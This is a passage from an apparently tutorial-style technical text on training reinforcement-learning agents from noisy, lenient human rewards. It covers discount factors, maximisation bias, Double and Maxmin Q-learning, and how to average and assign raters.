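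With only seven to ten people per condition, the success rates are uncertain. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), but it could easily explain the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 (p = 0.44).

If the task is continuing, so that finishing leads straight to another task, finishing no longer cuts off the praise. In a continuing version of finish-or-wait with γ = 0.9, the true values are 100 for finishing and 90 for waiting. A leniency of 1.2 raises them to 112 and 102, so the gap stays the same. In the continuing grid, 19 of 23 agents at γ = 0.99 succeeded fully, which Knox and Stone describe as the first successful training of a far-sighted agent on live human rewards. Success rates did not differ significantly among the discount factors below 1.

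A trainer in the episodic grid could also get the agent to the goal by punishing everything, since the agent would then learn to end the episode as quickly as possible. Knox and Stone's last experiment prevented this by adding a failure state closer to the start than the goal is, so that an agent that is always punished would end the episode there instead. VI-TAMER was far more likely to reach the goal ten times in the continuing version of this task than in the episodic one (p < 0.0001).

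Generous rewards still did harm in another of Knox and Stone's experiments. VI-TAMER can update every state only because the grid is so small, so they also tested an agent that plans ahead from its current position and, like Q-learning, mostly updates nearby states. Even in the continuing grid, this agent took almost three times as many steps to reach the goal for the first time.

Knox and Stone suspect that the cause was praise combined with initial values of zero. If the agent in the continuing finish-or-wait task tries waiting first and receives 1.2 each time, its estimate for waiting climbs towards 12, while its estimate for finishing, which it has never tried, stays at 0. The agent keeps waiting until it happens to explore, although the exact solution favours finishing. Maps of the learned values in the grid fit this explanation, because many states far from the agent's path still had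 their initial value of zero.

High initial estimates would encourage exploration, but Knox and Stone argue in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) that they work badly with a live trainer. The agent would spend a long time doing things the trainer had already discouraged, and would seem unable to learn. The reward model also changes constantly, so resetting the estimates after each change would throw away what the agent has learned, and setting them high only once would do little to encourage exploration under later models.

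The one advantage of local updates was that, in the episodic grid with the failure state, the agent that used them reached the goal ten times more often than VI-TAMER did (p = 0.037). Knox and Stone suggest that this was because the agent with local updates was worse at finding the positive circuits.

### What people mean by a reward

Trainers may create positive circuits because they use rewards to say "that was right" and assume the agent will understand. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) by asking 39 people to rate single moves by virtual dogs, which had to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Ratings ran from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats). Thirty-six people gave ratings that contained a positive circuit, even by their own judgement of which mixtures of reward and punishment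 a dog would accept. One circuit, which left the path and returned through the garden, earned an average net reward of 1.20.

These people's average rating across all moves was −0.03, so they weren't especially generous overall. The circuits resulted from which moves they praised. One group of 15 praised correct moves and punished wrong ones, but the punishment was too mild to cancel the praise a dog could earn by going back and starting again. Another 16 tended to praise any step onto the path, even one away from the house.

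In three further experiments with 180 people each, participants trained learning programs, including two versions of Q-learning. Programs that maximised reward learned to stay on the path, but people often failed to get them into the house. People training these programs didn't reduce their praise for intermediate steps any more than other trainers did. People also had less success with programs that were better at maximising reward, which agrees with Knox and Stone's result for local updates.

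Trainers' standards also change during training. Bahrpeyma cites a 2017 result by MacGlashan and colleagues that trainers reward improvement over the agent's current ability, and argues that such feedback is closer to an advantage than a reward. An advantage is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in the same state, including later consequences. An agent that treats such feedback as an ordinary reward and adds future values to it counts those consequences twice.

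In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm that succeeded half the time. They gave 1.71 times as much praise as blame when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 times as much when it had a cute one, although the difference between the faces was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). Eggers and colleagues also modified TAMER to turn praise into blame at random when a trainer seems too generous. In a small test with two-thirds positive feedback, this improved the agent's returns, but they remained negative after ten episodes. The method needs a reward from the environment to detect misplaced praise, and a designer who relies on human scores often doesn't have one.

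### What a low discount factor costs

Before Knox and Stone's work, projects that trained agents on human rewards had mostly used discount factors between 0 and 0.9, and apparently no one had noticed the pattern. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value. A discount factor is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long each step lasts.

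The main drawback of a low discount factor is that the agent cannot plan. If one action brings 4 now and another brings 10 two steps later, the second is worth 8.1 at γ = 0.9 but only 2.5 at γ = 0.5, where the agent takes the 4 instead. In Knox and Stone's grid, a reward on the last of the 19 moves keeps 83% of its value when discounted back to the start at γ = 0.99, 15% at γ = 0.9, and less than 0.2% at γ = 0.7. At low discount factors, the trainer has to guide the agent through almost every move.

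At γ = 0, the rater must account for all of each action's later effects, because the agent chooses well only if the best action in every state gets the highest score. A rater who can't foresee those effects can't teach the agent to act on them. Setting γ = 0 also doesn't help if people praise every step onto the path equally, because the agent then has no reason to prefer the direction that leads to the house.

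A far-sighted agent can also learn where the goal is, not just which moves to make. Knox and Stone tested this by blocking the shortest path after training agents in the continuing grid. Of the successful agents, 9 of 19 trained at γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. When they placed the agents on cells away from the usual path, 18 of the 19 trained at 0.99 reached the goal from every cell tested, though these agents may have visited more of those cells during training.

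### Choosing between a low discount factor, a continuing task and re-centred rewards

A low discount factor is the best choice when raters can reliably judge each action by its likely consequences. It requires no change to the task and works with local updates. Knox and Stone recommend it for current applications because realistic tasks are too large to update every state. If raters instead score immediate results, the agent has to plan and needs a higher γ. In finish-or-wait with leniency c, γ must stay below 10/(10 + c), which is 0.91 for c = 1 and 0.99 for c = 0.1. A designer who can estimate the leniency can use the same calculation, with the goal's reward in place of 10, and leave a margin for error.

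Making the task continuing lets the agent plan and protects against any uniform leniency. It can also eliminate some circuits caused by uneven leniency, because with γ close to 1 a circuit is optimal only if it yields more reward per step than repeated trips to the goal. When Ho and colleagues had people train a dog that gradually improved, the circuit through the garden still yielded 0.67 over six steps on the last day, or about 0.11 per step. A correct step on the path yielded about 0.65, so going to the house repeatedly would have produced more reward.

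A continuing task gives the agent a reason to finish quickly, because it can then start again sooner. Suppose careful work takes two steps and earns 10 at the end, while careless work takes one step and earns 6. At γ = 0.9, careful work is worth 9 in a single episode and careless work 6, so the agent works carefully. If a new task always follows, careful work is worth about 47 in total and careless work 60, so the agent works carelessly. This is the right choice if the designer wants as much output as possible, but not if each piece of work has to be good.

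Re-centring subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every score. As *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) explains, this cancels uniform leniency, because adding a constant c to every score also raises the average by c. In a continuing task, re-centring speeds up learning but does not improve the final policy. *Reward Centering* (2024) found large improvements for Q-learning and other methods in such tasks. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports average gains in reward per step of 8.5% to 158% on simulated robots.

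Re-centring may also reduce the harm from local updates. If the agent that keeps waiting has an average reward of 1.2, the centred reward for waiting is 0, so waiting no longer looks better than the untried alternative. Knox and Stone similarly suggested starting the reward model at an estimate of the average, but did not test it. In Q-learning, the average observed reward includes rewards from exploratory actions that the agent's best policy would not take, so *Reward Centering* uses a different estimate of the average when the agent learns about one policy while following another.

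In an episodic task, subtracting the average reward can make an agent prefer failing to reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is 20 moves away and has a true reward of 10, while every other move has a true reward of 0. An agent that goes straight there earns an average of 0.5 per step plus the leniency. Subtracting this average gives each ordinary step a reward of −0.5, and at γ = 0.99 the whole trip is worth −0.84. If there is a pit beside the agent that ends the episode with a true reward of 0, jumping in is worth −0.5, so the agent prefers the pit. To avoid this, the designer has to subtract only the leniency, which requires knowing the true reward of some behaviour.

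## What random noise does to the learned values

Suppose each rater's score in the finish-or-wait task differs from the true reward by a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Tabular Q-learning still converges to 10 for finishing and 9 for waiting if the step sizes shrink as Watkins and Dayan's proof requires, because the Bellman equation contains only the mean reward for each state and action. However, the agent needs more samples to converge than it would without noise, and until then some of its estimates are wrong in a consistent direction.

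### The cost in samples

The simplest case is an action that ends the episode, because the agent only has to estimate its mean reward. With a step size of 1/n on the nth visit, the estimate is the average of n scores, and its standard deviation is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If two such actions have n scores each, the difference between their estimates has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The gap between their true values, Δ, is at least two standard errors when n is at least 8σ²/Δ². With σ = 2, each action needs 32 scores for a gap of 1 and 3,200 for a gap of 0.1.

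With a constant step size α, each update keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old error and adds a fraction α of the new noise. In the long run the variance v of the estimate therefore satisfies v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ², which gives

v = ασ² / (2 − α)

A plain average of (2 − α)/α scores has the same variance. For σ = 2:

| Step size | Long-run standard deviation of the estimate | Plain average with the same precision | Updates needed to halve an initial error |
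|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 3 scores | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 19 scores | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 199 scores | 69 |

At a step size of 0.5, the typical error in the learned value of finishing is larger than the gap of 1 between finishing and waiting, so the agent keeps switching between them. A smaller step size fixes this but slows learning. Averaging several raters' scores lowers the reward noise σ itself.

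### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose a state offers ten actions whose true values are all 0, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the learning target for the previous step uses only the highest of the ten. That estimate usually belongs to an action whose value has been overestimated by chance, and it averages 1.54.

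With γ = 0.9, the target for an action that leads to this state is therefore too high by 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.38 on average. The excess is 1.25 one step earlier and 1.12 the step before that. If the agent could instead end the episode with a guaranteed reward of 1, it would still choose to enter the state with the ten worthless actions, because 1.38 is greater than 1.

The excess can also build up. If every state offers ten equally good actions with errors of this size, each step adds a new excess to the excess carried back from later steps, and the total approaches 1.54 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or about 13.8. This effect, called maximisation bias, changes the learned values as much as a reward bias of 1.38 on every step would, even though the rewards are right on average.

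Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced failures of Q-learning to this effect. They studied the errors of neural networks and similar methods, but noisy rewards cause the same problem in a table. If the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε and all n actions have the same true value, the target is too high by γc on average, where

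c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With two actions, c is a third of ε, and with ten it is 82% of ε. It is smaller when the actions' true values differ, and zero if the best action's error range doesn't overlap any other action's. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large excess in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and a small one in board games, where few moves are.

They also showed why a high discount factor makes the problem worse. Suppose the only reward is 1 for entering the goal. The values along the best path must rise towards the goal, or the agent may turn back. The last move is worth 1, and the move before it has a learned value of γ + γc, which is greater than 1 if γ exceeds 1/(1 + c). With five actions and ε = 0.1, this limit is about 0.94. In their simulated robot task, which had five actions, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above.

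Maximisation bias disappears as the estimates become more precise, but slowly. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, proved a lower bound for a state with k equally good actions and normally distributed rewards. If the agent tries each action about N times, the excess passed to the previous step is at least

γσ√(log k) / √(πN log 2)

Halving the excess in the highest estimate takes four times as many samples. The number of actions matters much less. Going from ten actions to 100 raises the average highest error from 1.54 to 2.51 standard deviations. With ten actions and σ = 2, reducing the excess to 0.1 takes about 950 scores per action.

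Overestimation does no harm if it raises the values of all available actions equally. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) adds that noise matters most when the gap between two actions' values is about as large as the errors in their estimates. The agent rarely confuses two actions when the gap is much larger, and loses little reward by confusing them when it is much smaller. But overestimation carried back from later states can reverse even a large gap when one action leads to a much noisier region than the other.

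### The roulette experiment

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) uses roulette to demonstrate how random noise affects learned values. A player can place any of 170 different $1 bets or walk away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average and leaves the player free to bet again. Walking away brings $0 and ends the episode, so it is the best choice. In each trial, the program updated the value of each of the 171 actions once, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95.

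After 100,000 trials with a step size of 1/n, Q-learning valued every bet at $22.63 to $22.67. The true value of a bet is about −$0.05, so an agent using these estimates would gamble forever.

The early trials explain much of this. If a bet on a single number wins on the first trial, its estimate becomes $35. On the second trial, the target for every bet includes 0.95 × 35, or about $33, even if the bet loses. Once the estimates for all the bets are too high by the same amount, each new target keeps 95% of that excess, so an update with step size 1/n removes only a fraction 0.05/n of it. After 100,000 trials, about 55% of an initial excess remains. Halving what remains would take about a million times as many trials.

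Van Hasselt also tried a step size of 1/n^0.8, which shrinks more slowly. By the same calculation, about 10% of an early excess remains after 100,000 trials, although new noise keeps adding to it. The bets were finally valued at between $9.58 and $9.64, which is better but still badly wrong. Both step sizes meet the conditions for convergence, so guaranteed convergence doesn't ensure accurate estimates after any realistic amount of training.

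Maximisation bias, like lenient praise, can keep an agent from finishing a task. In a gambling task, the value of each bet is too high because it includes the maximum of the noisy estimates for the next choice, while walking away has no next state to inflate its value. Random transitions can cause the same overestimation even when the rewards are exact.

### Double Q-learning

Q-learning overestimates because it uses the same noisy numbers to choose the next action and to evaluate it. Van Hasselt proposed separating these two jobs. Double Q-learning keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and updates one of them at random on each step. To update Q₁, it first finds the action a\* with the highest value in Q₁ for the next state, then looks up that action's value in Q₂:

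Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α [ y + γQ₂(s′, a\*) − Q₁(s, a) ]

To update Q₂, it swaps the roles of the tables. The agent can use the average of both tables to choose its actions.

In the example with ten worthless actions, Q₁ picks an action whose rewards happened to be high in the samples Q₁ learned from. Q₂ learned from different samples, so its error for that action still averages zero, and the overestimate disappears.

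When the true values differ, however, Double Q-learning tends to underestimate the highest one. Suppose the next state offers actions worth 10 and 9. If a single table's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate averages 10.20. With two tables, each gets half the data, so the standard deviation rises to 1.41. The first table picks the worse action 31% of the time, and the second table's estimate for the chosen action averages 10 − 0.31 = 9.69. Van Hasselt proved that using two independent, unbiased sets of estimates never overestimates the highest true value on average, and underestimates it on average whenever the first set has some chance of picking an inferior action.

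Double Q-learning converges to the exact action values under much the same conditions as Q-learning. In roulette, it came close to the right values far sooner than Q-learning. It didn't underestimate them significantly, presumably because the bets are almost equally good.

A second experiment shows that better decisions don't require more accurate values. In a small grid, every step before the goal gave −12 or +10 with equal probability, for a mean of −1, and the goal gave 5. Over 10,000 steps, Double Q-learning earned much more reward per step than Q-learning, even though its estimate for the starting state was hardly closer to the true value of 0.36. It earned more because of how the errors differed between actions.

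Other methods keep a single table and correct the target. *Two-Step Q-Learning* (Vijesh and Shreyas, 2024) describes two such methods. One subtracts an estimate of the excess, and the other combines two successive estimates. Both corrections have a noticeable effect only early in training, when most of the damage in roulette occurs.

### When overestimation helps

Overestimated values attract the agent to noisy parts of the task. This wastes time if those parts are bad, but it is useful exploration if they are good. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a task with one main choice. Moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Moving left leads to a state with eight actions, each of which ends the episode with a reward drawn uniformly between μ − 1 and μ + 1, where μ is the mean. The step size was 0.01, and the agent took a random action 10% of the time.

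When the mean reward μ was −0.1, moving right was best. All the methods learned this, and Double Q-learning was the fastest. When μ was +0.1 and the rest of the task was unchanged, moving left was best. Q-learning learned this the fastest, while Double Q-learning settled on the wrong policy. These results are averages over 5,000 runs.

Maxmin Q-learning lets a designer adjust the balance between overestimation and underestimation. It keeps N Q-tables, takes the lowest of the N estimates for each action, and uses the highest of these minima in the target. One table gives ordinary Q-learning, and adding tables moves the average error from positive to negative.

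Lan and colleagues derived formulas for the case where all actions have equal true values and the errors are independent and uniformly distributed. The table below applies these formulas to eight actions. It assumes that a single Q-table trained on all the data would have errors between −1 and 1, and that splitting the data among N Q-tables makes each one's error range √N times as wide.

| Number of tables | Average error of the value used in the target | Variance of each action's minimum, relative to one table |
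|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.78 | 1.00 |
| 2 | +0.57 | 1.33 |
| 3 | +0.23 | 1.35 |
| 4 | −0.12 | 1.28 |
| 8 | −1.24 | 0.95 |

Three or four tables come closest to removing the bias, but they increase the variance by about 30%. It takes at least eight tables to bring the variance below that of a single table, and by then the underestimate is larger than the original overestimate. The best number of tables also depends on the number of actions and how close their values are, so it is hard to set in advance.

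In a second test, Lan and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the reward of −1 per step in the mountain car task. All the methods performed similarly when the noise was small. When the noise had a standard deviation of 50, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps, and Double Q-learning still had runs of more than 400 steps after many episodes. Maxmin Q-learning was much more stable. Overestimation is harmful in this task because every extra step lowers the total reward.

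### Methods that adapt during training

A single setting may not suit the whole task. Döring and colleagues describe a task where both standard methods can fail. The agent can go left, go right or stop for a reward of 0. Going left leads to several very noisy actions with a slightly negative mean reward, and going right leads to less noisy actions with a slightly positive mean reward. Q-learning can overvalue the left side, while Double Q-learning can undervalue both sides and stop.

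ADDQ therefore sets the correction separately for each state and action. It learns two estimates of the whole distribution of returns, instead of only its mean, and measures noise by the spread of each distribution. If an action's variance is more than 1.25 times the average for that state, Q-learning's value for the next state gets a weight of 0.25 in the target and Double Q-learning's gets 0.75. If the variance is less than 0.75 times the average, the weights are reversed. Otherwise, both are 0.5.

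In a 4-by-4 grid with a noisy, low-reward region and a decoy goal, ADDQ had much smaller errors than either method alone. On ten Atari games, it scored better overall and never failed completely, while each of the others did on some games. On simulated robots, it did worse than a simpler rule that always takes the lower of two estimates.

One weakness of ADDQ is that the variance of the returns doesn't shrink as the agent collects more data, although the errors in their estimated means do. ADDQ therefore treats its value estimates for a noisy action as unreliable even when they are accurate. This should do little harm, since by then its two estimates are nearly equal and their weights hardly affect the result.

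Other methods change the target over time. Fox and colleagues start with an average over the next actions and gradually give more weight to the best one, because the apparent best action is unreliable while the estimates are still poor. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, instead start with the maximum, which makes learning fast, and move towards the average value of the actions the current policy would take. Noise hardly biases that average, because positive and negative errors cancel.

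In a small test with artificial noise, using only the maximum learned quickly but settled on inflated values, and using only the average learned slowly. Changing gradually between the two was both fast and accurate. On ten simulated movement tasks, adding this gradual change to SAC, a standard method, raised the mean score from 658 to 746.

A schedule that starts with the average protects the early estimates from large errors that are slow to disappear, as in roulette. One that starts with the maximum makes sense if early overestimation leads to useful exploration and the accuracy of the final values matters most.

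### The low-variance trap

Noise can also make an agent stop choosing a good action. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, and each pull ends the episode. The first always gives a reward of 0. The second gives a reward of 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the agent kept pulling the second lever and used a constant step size of 0.05, its estimate of that lever's value would have a standard deviation of 0.40 and would be below 0 about 0.6% of the time.

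When that happens, the agent switches to the first lever, whose estimate stays at exactly 0. The second lever's estimate stays negative because the agent no longer collects the payoffs that would correct it. Only a random exploratory pull of the second lever can raise its estimate again. Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019) call this the "Boring Areas Trap" in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*.

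*Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* (Vivanti, 2021) used the same payoffs and step size, but with γ = 0.95 and no end to the episode. The 100 agents started with a strong preference for the better lever, and their exploration slowly declined. All of them eventually switched to the lever that paid nothing. In a milder version, where the worse lever's payoffs also varied a little, one agent switched to that lever at episode 40 and didn't return to the better one until episode 320.

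The first result is hard to reconcile with the update rule Vivanti gives. While an agent pulls the zero lever, the update target is 0.95 times that lever's own estimate, so the estimate shrinks until it falls below the better lever's estimate, unless the better lever's estimate is negative. That should almost never happen, because the better lever's estimate starts at 20 and has a standard deviation of only about 1.8. A permanent trap is much easier to explain if the payoffs end the episode or γ is 0.

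Haupt and Narayanan's *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) provides firmer evidence. They consider an agent that averages all the rewards from each action, usually takes the action with the highest average, and explores less and less over time but keeps trying every action. The safe action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives a random reward from a symmetric distribution with mean 0. They prove that the probability of choosing the safe action approaches 1.

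The proof tracks the running total of the risky action's payoffs. While the total is positive, the agent takes that action on almost every step, so the total changes quickly and may soon turn negative. While it is negative, the agent takes the action only when exploring, so the total changes slowly and stays negative for a long time. By the same reasoning, if the agent always explores on 10% of its steps, the safe action has the higher estimate with a long-run probability of about 81%.

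When the two means are equal, this preference does not reduce expected reward. If the risky action is better, the preference eventually fades, but the agent loses reward in the meantime. Human raters could create these conditions if they agree about routine behaviour but disagree about unusual behaviour. The agent would then tend to avoid unusual actions even if their average scores were just as high.

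The same agent can be affected by both maximisation bias, which raises the estimated value of a move that leads to a choice among noisy actions, and the low-variance trap, which keeps the agent from correcting a low estimate of a noisy action. This combination may explain why Double Q-learning failed when the noisy state in Lan and colleagues' task was the better one. All eight actions in that state are equally good, so independent, unbiased estimates would not produce an underestimate. But estimates based on the agent's own choices tend to stay low after unluckily low rewards, and Double Q-learning removes the overestimation that would otherwise draw the agent back to the state.

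The simplest remedy is to keep exploring. A smaller step size also helps, because the better action's estimate then rarely falls far enough to make the agent switch actions. Haupt and Narayanan prove that adding a bonus to actions with few samples removes the preference for safe actions. Vivanti and colleagues instead add artificial noise to the less noisy rewards, so that a lucky or unlucky run can lead the agent out of the trap as easily as into it. The added noise helped most agents in their lever task, but it makes every estimate that depends on those rewards less precise.

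### Choosing an update rule

A designer can estimate σ by scoring the same behaviour several times. The formula for a constant step size then gives the approximate error in each action value. When the actions are equally good, the excess is that error multiplied by 0.56 for two actions, 1.03 for four or 1.54 for ten. With σ = 2, a step size of 0.1 and four actions, the excess is about 0.47. If every state is like this, it can build up to about 4.3 at γ = 0.9.

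If the build-up is small compared with the gaps between action values, ordinary Q-learning is good enough. If not, the first thing to try is a smaller step size, at least late in training. A step size of 0.01 reduces the build-up to about 1.3. A step size of 1/n is a poor choice when γ is high, because early errors then take a long time to disappear.

If the excess is still too large, the choice depends on where the noise is:

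- **Noise mostly in bad regions, or on steps that delay finishing:** Double Q-learning, or Maxmin Q-learning with several tables, keeps the agent from being drawn there.
- **Noise mostly in good regions:** ordinary Q-learning is better, because its overestimates encourage the agent to explore them.
- **Noise in both, or in unknown places:** ADDQ is a reasonable choice. The alternative is to try Maxmin Q-learning with different numbers of tables and compare the returns of the resulting policies.
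- **Much more noise on some actions than on others in the same state:** the agent needs continued exploration or a bonus for rarely tried actions, whichever update rule it uses.

To check the choice of update rule, the designer can run the learned policy many times from the same state, without exploration, and compare the average return with the learned value. If the learned value is much higher, the agent is still overestimating. This check cannot detect reward bias, because the bias affects both numbers equally. None of these update rules corrects that bias either.

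## Deciding how many raters to average, and how

Averaging several raters' scores can remove some of the reward bias that the update rules leave in place. How much it removes depends on which errors the raters share.

### Three parts of a rater's error

When rater i scores action a in state s, the score is

yᵢ = r(s, a) + B(s, a) + uᵢ(s, a) + ε

The common bias, B, is the average error of all the raters a designer might recruit. If people in general reward an agent for pausing because it looks careful, that error is part of B. The rater's own bias, uᵢ, is rater i's usual score for a behaviour minus the average rater's usual score for it. This bias averages to zero over all raters but stays the same each time rater i scores that behaviour. The last part, ε, is noise that changes even when the same rater scores the same behaviour twice.

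Arbuzov (2026) uses a similar split in *Decision System Engineering* to model hiring panels, peer review and juries of language models. Arbuzov adds that raters who work together may share part of their individual biases, for example because they had the same training. The common bias and this panel-wide part make up the panel's shared bias, which no average over the panel removes.

Own bias acts as noise if a randomly chosen rater scores each visit, but it never averages out if one person scores them all.

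A designer can measure fresh noise by having raters score the same behaviour again, but a language model's second score may be only a saved copy of its first. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) collected 350,000 scores from nine language-model judges. At first, the service that relayed the requests returned saved answers for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

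### What an average removes

Suppose that the errors of k raters each have variance σ², and that the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is k variances of σ² plus k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

σ² [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/k ]

The average of k independent raters would have variance σ²/k. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would vary as much as that of the actual panel:

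k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

However large the panel, this number stays below 1/ρ.

| Raters on the panel | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.11 |

The formula applies separately to bias and to noise, which can have different correlations. Arbuzov gives the example of twelve raters with such similar training that their own biases have a correlation of 0.9. Together they remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent raters would. Their fresh noise is independent, so averaging reduces it to 0.29 of one rater's. Their average score therefore hardly changes when they repeat the ratings, but it is almost as biased as a single rater's.

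In the finish-or-wait task, the agent waits forever if the bias on waiting exceeds 1. Suppose that finishing is always scored correctly, that there is no common bias, and that raters' own biases on waiting are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If one fixed rater scores everything, the chance that the agent learns to wait is 16%. The chance is 15% with a fixed panel of twelve raters whose biases have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, and 0.03% with twelve independent raters.

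The effective number of raters doesn't account for their shared bias, which averaging doesn't reduce even when ρ is 0. If all raters tend to score waiting 1.2 points too high, the agent wrongly waits 58% of the time with one rater and 76% of the time with twelve independent raters. The larger panel makes this mistake more likely because its average error is more reliably close to 1.2 points.

### How to spend a rating budget

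A designer with a limited budget can pay for several ratings of each visit or for more visits with one rating each. Suppose each visit costs v and each rating costs c. A rating has variance σ², which includes the raters' biases if the designer draws raters at random for each visit. The rest of the learning target has variance τ² across visits because the next state may differ. This variance also includes any luck in the outcome that all raters of a visit see.

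With k independent ratings per visit, the learning target has variance τ² + σ²/k. A budget of M pays for M/(v + kc) visits, so the average of all the targets has variance

(v + kc)(τ² + σ²/k) / M

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on k. One is kcτ², which grows with k, and the other is vσ²/k, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of ratings per visit is

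k = (σ/τ) √(v/c)

For example, let σ = 2, τ = 1, v = 4 and c = 1, so k = 4 ratings per visit. A budget of 800 then covers 100 visits, and the average target has a variance of 0.020. One rating per visit would allow 160 visits but give a variance of 0.031. The exact number of ratings isn't critical, since two or eight per visit would raise the variance by only 12.5%.

If visits cost nothing, as in a cheap simulator or a store of old recordings, the formula gives 0, so the designer should buy the minimum of one rating per visit. A second rating of the same visit reduces only the rating noise, whereas a rating of a new visit also averages out the randomness in what happens next. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) similarly concludes that, when training classifiers with cheap examples and expensive labels, it is better to label many examples once than a few examples repeatedly,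 provided the labellers are good enough. If visits are expensive, as with a physical robot, several ratings per visit are worth buying. For example, if a visit costs 100 times as much as a rating and σ equals τ, the best number of ratings per visit is ten.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, study the same choice for REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method. They let the noise variance depend on the price of annotation and show that the best price minimises

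price × noise variance at that price

The designer should buy the most accurate annotations available if the variance falls faster than the price rises, and the cheapest if it falls more slowly. Averaging independent raters falls exactly between these cases, because doubling the number of raters doubles the price and halves the variance. If the raters' errors on each visit are correlated, some noise remains at any price, and Timor and colleagues show that the cheapest annotations are then best.

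The criterion of Timor and colleagues counts only the variance that noisy rewards add. It omits τ², the variance from the randomness of the agent's experience, which more visits also reduce, so it is too favourable to expensive ratings. Suppose visits are free and τ is 1. An ordinary rating costs 1 and has a variance of 4, while an expert's costs 2 and has a variance of 1.6. The criterion compares cost times variance, so the expert is better, at 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 against 1 × 4 = 4. With τ² included, the ordinary rater is slightly better, at 1 × (1 + 4) = 5 against 2 × (1 + 1.6) = 5.2.

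The budget rule also assumes that the agent weights all its targets equally. With a constant step size, extra visits stop improving the estimate once training has settled, so a designer who adds visits should also lower the step size.

More importantly, the rule assumes that different raters score different visits. If one rater scores everything, extra visits don't reduce that rater's own bias. Anand found this limit in language-model judges that scored 42 AI systems on a fixed scale. Reliability means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the systems. On the MT-Bench questions, a single judge's reliability levelled off at 0.60 however many questions it scored. When Anand included only the six current models among the judges, a single judge's reliability levelled off at about 0.80.

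A larger pool of raters reduces the effect of their individual biases without requiring more ratings per visit. If those biases are independent with a standard deviation of 1, a pool of 20 raters taking turns at random leaves an average bias that is typically about 1/√20 = 0.22, even if only one of them scores each visit.

### Why random assignment matters

Suppose the designer has two raters for the finish-or-wait task. One scores everything 1 point too high and the other scores everything 1 point too low, so their biases average to zero. For convenience, the designer has the lenient rater score all the waiting and the strict rater score all the finishing. The observed rewards are then 1 for each step of waiting and 9 for finishing. Waiting forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is more than 9, so the agent never finishes.

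If a coin toss decides which rater scores each step, the two biases cancel for each action, and the learned values converge to the correct ones, 10 for finishing and 9 for waiting. The differences between the raters become noise with a standard deviation of 1, which averages out with more visits.

The problem can return if raters choose their own tasks, if specialists each handle one type of behaviour, or if raters work in shifts. With a step size of 0.1, the scores from before the last 44 visits together have less than 1% of the weight in the estimate, so if the lenient rater works the last shift, the final values mostly reflect that rater's scores.

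Choosing a rater at random for each episode doesn't always weight the raters equally either. If the agent learns during the episode, a lenient rater's scores lead it to wait more, so that rater scores more waits. A strict rater's scores soon lead the agent to finish. With one rater of each kind, the lenient rater therefore supplies more than half of the scores for waiting, although each rates half of the episodes. To avoid this, the designer can draw a new rater for every step or keep the policy fixed during each episode.

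Separate teams of raters also make results less reproducible. In simulations for *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), giving each batch of items its own team added variation between batches. On a dataset of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

### Mean, median and majority vote

Q-learning converges to the solution for the mean observed reward, so a good way of combining scores gives the right result on average. The plain mean does this if the raters' biases cancel. Its main weakness is its sensitivity to extreme scores. If one of five raters types 1,000 instead of 0, the mean rises by 200 unless the designer clips each score before averaging.

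The median would remain at 0, but it also discards correct scores from a minority. Suppose an action has a hidden fault and a true reward of −10, but only 30% of raters notice the fault. The others score it 0. The mean score averages −3 for any panel size. The median of five raters' scores averages −1.6 and the median of eleven averages −0.8, so enlarging the panel increases the median's error.

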